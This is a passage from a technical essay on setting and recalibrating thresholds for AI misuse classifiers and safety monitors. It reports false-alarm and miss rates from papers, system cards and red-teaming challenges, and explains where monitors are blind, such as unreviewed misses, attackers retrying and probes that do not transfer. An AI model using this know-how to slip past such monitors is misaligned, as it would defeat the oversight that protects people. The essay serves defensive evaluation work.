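MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts, and some of the harmless ones come from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts therefore get low scores, so a threshold tuned on them is too low for real users. Fresh Dolly prompts also get low scores, and MTK's false-alarm rate on them was close to 5%. A held-out sample from the tuning source can be used to measure overfitting, but not to detect this mismatch between Dolly prompts and those of real users.

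Tuning on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also reduced the number of attacks caught. For a linear probe on Vicuna, one of the models, the average catch rate across twelve families of attack fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. Much of the probe's apparent success before tuning had depended on flagging far more harmless prompts than intended.

Sampling error can still change the miss rate a lot. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of one family of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. With 200 harmless prompts, chance alone can easily move the threshold that far.

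The same threshold can also flag different shares of two collections of real prompts. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a similar collection put through the same filters. Thresholds raised to flag 1% of LMSYS-Chat flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. With the higher threshold, 328 of the 344 test requests got past one probe, up from 259.

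### When 192 examples are really 24

A tuning sample can hold much less information than its size suggests. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, studied a detector that compares an AI agent's reply with the documents the agent has read. It flags replies that copy too much, because the agent may be passing on an instruction hidden in a document. Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models and set a threshold for each model that allowed at most three false alarms. The thresholds produced no false alarms on those replies, but on 192 new legitimate replies from each model, they produced 15 (7.8%) for one model and 69 (35.9%) for the other.

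If the replies were independent draws from one source, a threshold above all 192 scores would have a true false-alarm rate of more than 1.5% only one time in twenty. But the 192 replies came from 24 request templates, each used with eight documents. If replies from the same template tend to get similar scores, the sample may contain little more information than 24 independent replies would, and the 1.5% limit rises to about 12%. Chance could then explain the 7.8%, but could hardly explain the 35.9%.

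Xiao changed both the request templates and the document format between the two sets, so the experiment can't show which change increased the false-alarm rate. In an earlier run, where the tuning and test replies shared templates, the tuned threshold produced no false alarms on the test replies, which is consistent with either explanation.

Whether the failure on new templates is sampling error or distribution shift depends on what the developer counts as the source. If the source is these 24 templates, new templates are a distribution shift. If the source is all the requests users might make, the developer has sampled 24 templates from it, and the failure on new ones is partly sampling error. Using 192 as the sample size in the VC penalty would then make the penalty too small. The developer should use the number of templates as the sample size, or hold out whole templates for the fresh sample.

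The recalibrated threshold also missed 18 of the 19 replies that did pass on an instruction. At its default setting, the detector had flagged 11 of them.

Xiao also found an error in the detector's public code. The code estimated error rates at a threshold by interpolating between points on a curve instead of counting flags. For one version of the detector, it reported a false-alarm rate of 50.0%, when the correct rate was 1.5%.

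### When no threshold works

Adjusting the threshold helps only if the scores still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, trained probes on two models that read images and text, and set thresholds with a target of false alarms on 5% of harmless inputs. On unseen images from the same benchmark, the false alarm rate was between 2.2% and 6.7%. The researchers had only 264 to 343 harmless examples for each threshold, so chance could explain most of that spread. When they applied thresholds from VSCBench to another benchmark, MSSBench, the rate ranged from 1.7% to 13.6%, and in the other direction it ranged from 55.0% to 79.5%.

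Resetting the thresholds on harmless examples from the new benchmark brought false alarms back to about 5%, though the rate had to be close to that because the researchers measured it on the same examples. But the probes then caught only 6.4% to 14.4% of harmful inputs. Even with the best possible threshold, chosen using all the labels, they caught at most 14.8%, while probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34.4% to 88.9%. The transferred probes ranked inputs little better than chance, so they needed new training data as well as a new threshold.

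Zhang and colleagues also show that a supposedly fresh sample can give misleading results. MSSBench uses the same photograph with several requests. When they split the data by request text, 58.5% of the examples shared a photograph with the training data, and one probe caught 88.0% of harmful inputs, compared with 29.9% when no photographs were shared. A developer who used the first split would have seen almost no overfitting and blamed the later failure entirely on the new source.

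Updating the underlying model can be a milder case. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes still ranked requests well after an update, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms drifted. It drifted less after updates to a model that had already been through safety and instruction training than after updates to a raw base model. When the probes still rank requests well, resetting the threshold should be enough.

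### Retuning on ten pairs

If distribution shift is the larger problem, even a very small sample from the new source may be more useful than a large one from the old source. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, where they tested detectors on cases that follow or break written rules, such as limits on how long a company may keep personal data. Several of the detectors are guard models made for misuse detection, though the task here is slightly different. When the researchers used one fixed threshold for their own probe across different kinds of data, its false alarm rate rose to between 77% and 94%, so they reset the threshold for each kind.

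They compared the guards' built-in thresholds with thresholds reset using ten labelled pairs. The scores below are F1, which is high only if a detector catches most violations and most of its flags are correct.

| Detector | F1, built-in threshold | F1, reset with ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.158 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard | 0.124 | 0.715 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.094 | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.265 | 0.580 |
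| General language model as judge | 0.831 | 0.817 |

Resetting the threshold greatly improved the four guards, whose built-in thresholds missed most violations. The general language model's threshold was already suitable, and resetting it lowered F1 by only 0.014. Ten pairs are few enough to overfit, but here the loss from overfitting was much smaller than the gain from using the right kind of data. F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, so the balance could be different for a developer who counts a miss as 100 false alarms.

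Structural risk minimisation (SRM) would have kept the built-in thresholds. With 20 labelled examples and equal error costs, its VC penalty for tuning is equivalent to 55 percentage points of error. A guard that misses every violation and raises no false alarms has a 50% error rate on a balanced sample, so even a perfect new threshold could reduce its error by only 50 points.

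## Deployed classifiers: missing labels and users who adapt

A live product supplies plenty of requests from the source where the threshold will be used, but few have labels, and users can react to the classifier's decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures for several generations of its classifiers. These initially screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

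### From 0.38% to 0.05%

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the first version, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary users' conversations by 0.38 percentage points. That was about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer system, from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Shadow deployment normally means that a classifier scores real requests but its verdicts don't affect users.

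The two figures measure different things. The first is the increase in refusals compared with an unguarded model, counted in conversations, and the second is the share of all queries that the system flagged. Cunningham and colleagues also give a production rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that, whereas Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* announces an 87% reduction. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

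The 0.05% includes any harmful queries that the system flagged, although Anthropic's announcement presents it as the rate for harmless ones. Including them hardly affects the false-alarm rate, which can't be much above 0.05% if nearly all traffic is harmless. It matters more for misses, because a system can't catch more harmful queries than it flags. If one query in a thousand sought help with such weapons, a system that flags 0.05% of queries, or one in two thousand, would miss at least half of them. Such queries are presumably much rarer than that, but we can't infer how rare from the flag rate.

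### Two thresholds in a row

The newer system is a two-stage cascade. If a probe's score for an exchange passes a first threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and compares the result with a second threshold. Out of every 100,000 queries in the shadow deployment, about 5,500 reached the second stage and the system flagged about 50.

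The first threshold can be much lower than the second because a false alarm costs less there. Suppose that a miss costs 100, wrongly refusing a user costs 1, and running the second classifier costs 0.01. If the second classifier always decided correctly, escalating a query would lower the expected cost whenever the query's probability of harm exceeded 0.01/100, or one in 10,000. The cutoff for refusing is still 1/101. The first threshold also needs to be low because a harmful query that the probe lets through never reaches the second classifier.

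In an earlier version of the cascade, which used a small language model in place of the probe, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, in which people try to break the system on purpose. They set the second so that the larger classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, the collection of real users' conversations.

Neither threshold comes from maximising an empirical utility. Setting the second doesn't involve searching over labelled harmful examples, so it can't overfit to a small sample of them. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, chance would typically move a flag rate of 0.1% by no more than 0.02 percentage points either way. The first threshold depends on harmful examples and could overfit, but Su's penalty wouldn't help because all pairs of thresholds belong to one class.

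Setting a threshold by its flag rate has a weakness too, because the rate may change on other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the older design and one of the intermediate designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In production, the older design refused 0.073% of queries and the intermediate one 0.038%.

To combine the classifiers' scores, they also picked the weights that let the fewest attacks through on the test set itself, which makes the result somewhat too favourable. For the probe and the larger classifier, however, equal weights did almost as well, so the bias is probably small.

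### Figures from later models

Anthropic's more capable model Claude Fable 5 has much broader safeguards. When one of its classifiers fires, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A rate per session can't be compared directly with a rate per query. If each session had 20 queries, and each query had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering the safeguards, about 5% of sessions would trigger them.

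An average can also hide large differences between topics. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in outside tests. If the safeguards caused the whole drop, they changed the result on at least 37.6% of the questions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. The cost-derived cutoff rests on the same reasoning, and the case for a low cutoff is stronger when flagged queries go to a weaker model instead of being refused. If a switch costs the user a tenth as much as a refusal, the cutoff falls from 1/101 to 1/1,001, provided that the weaker model gives an attacker no useful help.

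By August 2026, Anthropic had cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its own testing. It did this by rewriting the rules that define harmful content and retraining the classifier, so the reduction doesn't come from the threshold alone. The company checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use requests, but gave no miss rate. Without that rate, we can't tell how much of the reduction came from better classification and how much from accepting more misses.

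OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar two-stage design, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and a reasoning model then decides whether to block the response. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work and says the company will keep calibrating them, but it gives no error rates for live traffic.

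The system card includes an outside test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which covers both refusals by the model and blocks by the safeguards. The table compares Astra with its predecessor.

| Error | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, requests that SecureBio thought the system should refuse | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| False alarms, benign requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1% of requests were harmful, Astra would raise about 22 extra false alarms for each extra catch, which is worthwhile when a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm. If 0.1% were harmful, it would raise about 220, which is too many at the same weighting. These figures probably overstate the false alarms in ordinary use, because most everyday requests are further from the boundary than the benign questions in a biology test.

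### Plenty of evidence on one error

Measuring a flag rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value takes about 770,000 queries, none of which need labels, and a popular product can collect that many. Misses are much harder to measure because someone has to determine which requests were harmful.

Developers therefore measure misses mostly on examples they have written, commissioned or collected. Anthropic tested the first version of its classifiers on 10,000 synthetic attacks, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without them. OpenAI tested its monitor on difficult cases from live traffic, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in production. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the cybersecurity classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples in a test. Such a test can't distinguish between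 two classifiers that both pass it, and its miss rate applies to live traffic only if real attackers send similar requests.

Even large collections can contain little independent evidence. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. If these were independent, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz margin on the miss rate would be 1.6 percentage points. But one person may produce hundreds of variations on a single idea. The researchers used only exchanges from people whose work wasn't used in training. This avoids testing a classifier on ideas it has already seen, but it doesn't make the exchanges independent.

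They also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the new system. The new system's rate is just over a quarter of the older design's, but if both were equally easy to break, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new system about 15% of the time. That calculation treats attempts as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

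### Labels only above the threshold

A developer could try to replace these artificial examples with labels from live traffic. Flagged requests are the easiest to label, since there are few of them and users complain about mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to the weaker model, though Fable 5 answered it normally by the time the article appeared. Missed harms don't bring similar complaints, because an attacker whose request gets through has no reason to report it.

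Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels: the classifier's own decisions determine which examples get a label. Take a million requests, with the same error rates as in the first example of a misuse classifier (a 20% miss rate, a 1% false-alarm rate and a prevalence of 0.1%):

| | Harmful | Harmless | Does anyone review them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | Yes |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | No |

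Reviewers who see only the flagged requests learn that about 7% of flags are correct, but they learn nothing about the 200 misses. The classifier caught every harmful request in their data, so the measured miss rate is zero.

Retuning on these labels can raise the threshold but never gives a reason to lower it. The data contain no requests below the current threshold, so every lower threshold has the same empirical utility as the current one. Suppose that 2% of requests just above the threshold are harmful, which is enough to justify flagging them if a missed harm costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1. If reviewers label 50 of those requests, they find no harmful ones 36% of the time, and empirical utility then favours a higher threshold. After the change, nobody reviews such requests, so later data can't correct the mistake. Su's penalty can't prevent this because it is the same for both thresholds.

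The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged requests as well, which requires stored traffic. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes a 30-day retention window for Anthropic's newest models. The stated purposes of this retention include catching new attacks and reducing false alarms.

Random review takes a lot of time when harm is rare. In the example, only one unflagged request in about 4,900 is harmful. A team that reviews 30,000 of them, at one minute each, spends 500 hours and can expect to find six misses. Scaling those six up to all unflagged requests gives the correct miss rate of about 20%, but with a 95% range from 8% to 35%. If the team finds no misses, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 11%.

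The team can find misses with fewer reviews by sampling more heavily from requests that score just below the threshold. If the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests contain 150 of the 200 misses, 15,000 reviews in that group would find about 45 misses, compared with three in a random sample of all unflagged requests. In a two-stage system, the exchanges that the first stage escalates and the second clears are a natural choice for this group. The team still has to sample the rest, because a well-disguised attack may get a very low score, and it has to weight each group by its share of traffic.

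A language model could do the reviewing, but harmful requests are so rare here that even a very accurate model gives misleading totals. If it wrongly marks one harmless request in a thousand as harmful, it adds 989 false misses to the 200 real ones, and the apparent miss rate rises from 20% to 60%. People can check the roughly 1,200 requests it marks instead of reading a million, but they won't find attacks that both the classifier and the reviewing model miss.

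The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a measurement with mild selective labelling. To measure how often its classifiers block searches for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic picked out by its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it. This method is reasonable for finding false alarms in a specialised area, but the sample can't include harmful requests that the probes missed. If the probes miss the same kinds of harmful request as the classifier's first stage, the sample will overstate how much harm the classifier catches.

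### Users who try again

Even a fully labelled sample of last month's traffic may not satisfy Su's assumption that examples are drawn independently from the same source as later requests. People whose requests are blocked can rephrase them, so later requests depend on what the classifier has already flagged.

Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 shows how much persistence can matter. The company invited people to get past its first classifiers and left the classifiers unchanged for a week. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. An estimate based on the first five days would have been too optimistic about the last two. Participants had advantages that real attackers wouldn't, because they got automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't fix weaknesses as they came to light.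 The company says that in a live product it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers in response.

Repeated attempts weaken a cap on the miss rate even if attackers learn nothing from them. At a miss rate of 5%, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one request through. An attacker who instead keeps trying until one attempt succeeds sends five requests on average at a miss rate of 20%, and 20 at a miss rate of 5%. A stricter threshold can therefore raise the prevalence of harmful requests even if the number of attackers stays the same, so the developer can't treat prevalence as fixed when weighting the two errors.

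Harmless users adapt too. A biologist who keeps getting the weaker model may stop asking Fable 5 about biology. The false-alarm rate measured across all traffic would then fall, even though the classifier had not improved.

Developers also add dependence between examples on purpose. OpenAI may restrict an account more tightly after repeated warning signs, so the same request can get through from one account but not from another. This makes it harder for attackers to keep trying. A developer could treat an account's history as one more feature of the request, but that history partly results from the classifier's earlier decisions, so the examples still wouldn't be independent.

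Su's theory also requires that flagging a case doesn't change its probability of harm. This requirement is doubtful for classifiers that check an answer as the model writes it, because stopping the answer can prevent the harmful part from appearing. Reviewers then can't tell from the record whether the flag was correct. A shadow deployment avoids this problem by letting the answer continue, but it can't show how users would respond to being blocked.

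The right threshold may even depend on what users can see. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, an online discussion thread, quotes a post in which Anthropic's developer account said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false alarms until the classifiers improve.

### What recalibration can restore

A developer can bring the flag rate back to its target by resetting the threshold on recent traffic. This needs no labels, so the developer can do it every week and after every model change. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. With recent labelled examples, a developer can also correct for a change in prevalence, as long as the scores still rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

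Holding the flag rate constant is risky during a wave of attacks, because attacks can outnumber the allowed flags. If a developer allows 500 flags per million requests and 2,000 of those requests are attacks, the classifier must miss at least 1,500 of them. Automatically resetting the threshold to keep the flag rate constant would raise it just when more requests deserved a flag.

Keeping a guarantee on misses up to date takes a steady supply of new harmful examples. With the order-statistic algorithm, 59 harmful examples are enough to cap the miss rate at 5% with 95% confidence. If a developer repeats this every month with a new sample, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve thresholds breaks the cap can be as high as 46%. Reducing that chance to 5% for the whole year takes at least 107 new harmful examples a month. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, finding that many means labelling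 about 107,000 random requests a month. Reusing the same examples would save work, but after several rounds of changes the developer would be fitting the classifier to them.

The guarantee also covers only requests like those in the latest sample. If attackers find a new approach the day after recalibration, the threshold may miss it until someone notices and labels an example. If the classifier gives the new attacks the same scores as harmless requests, the developer has to retrain it or add another safeguard.
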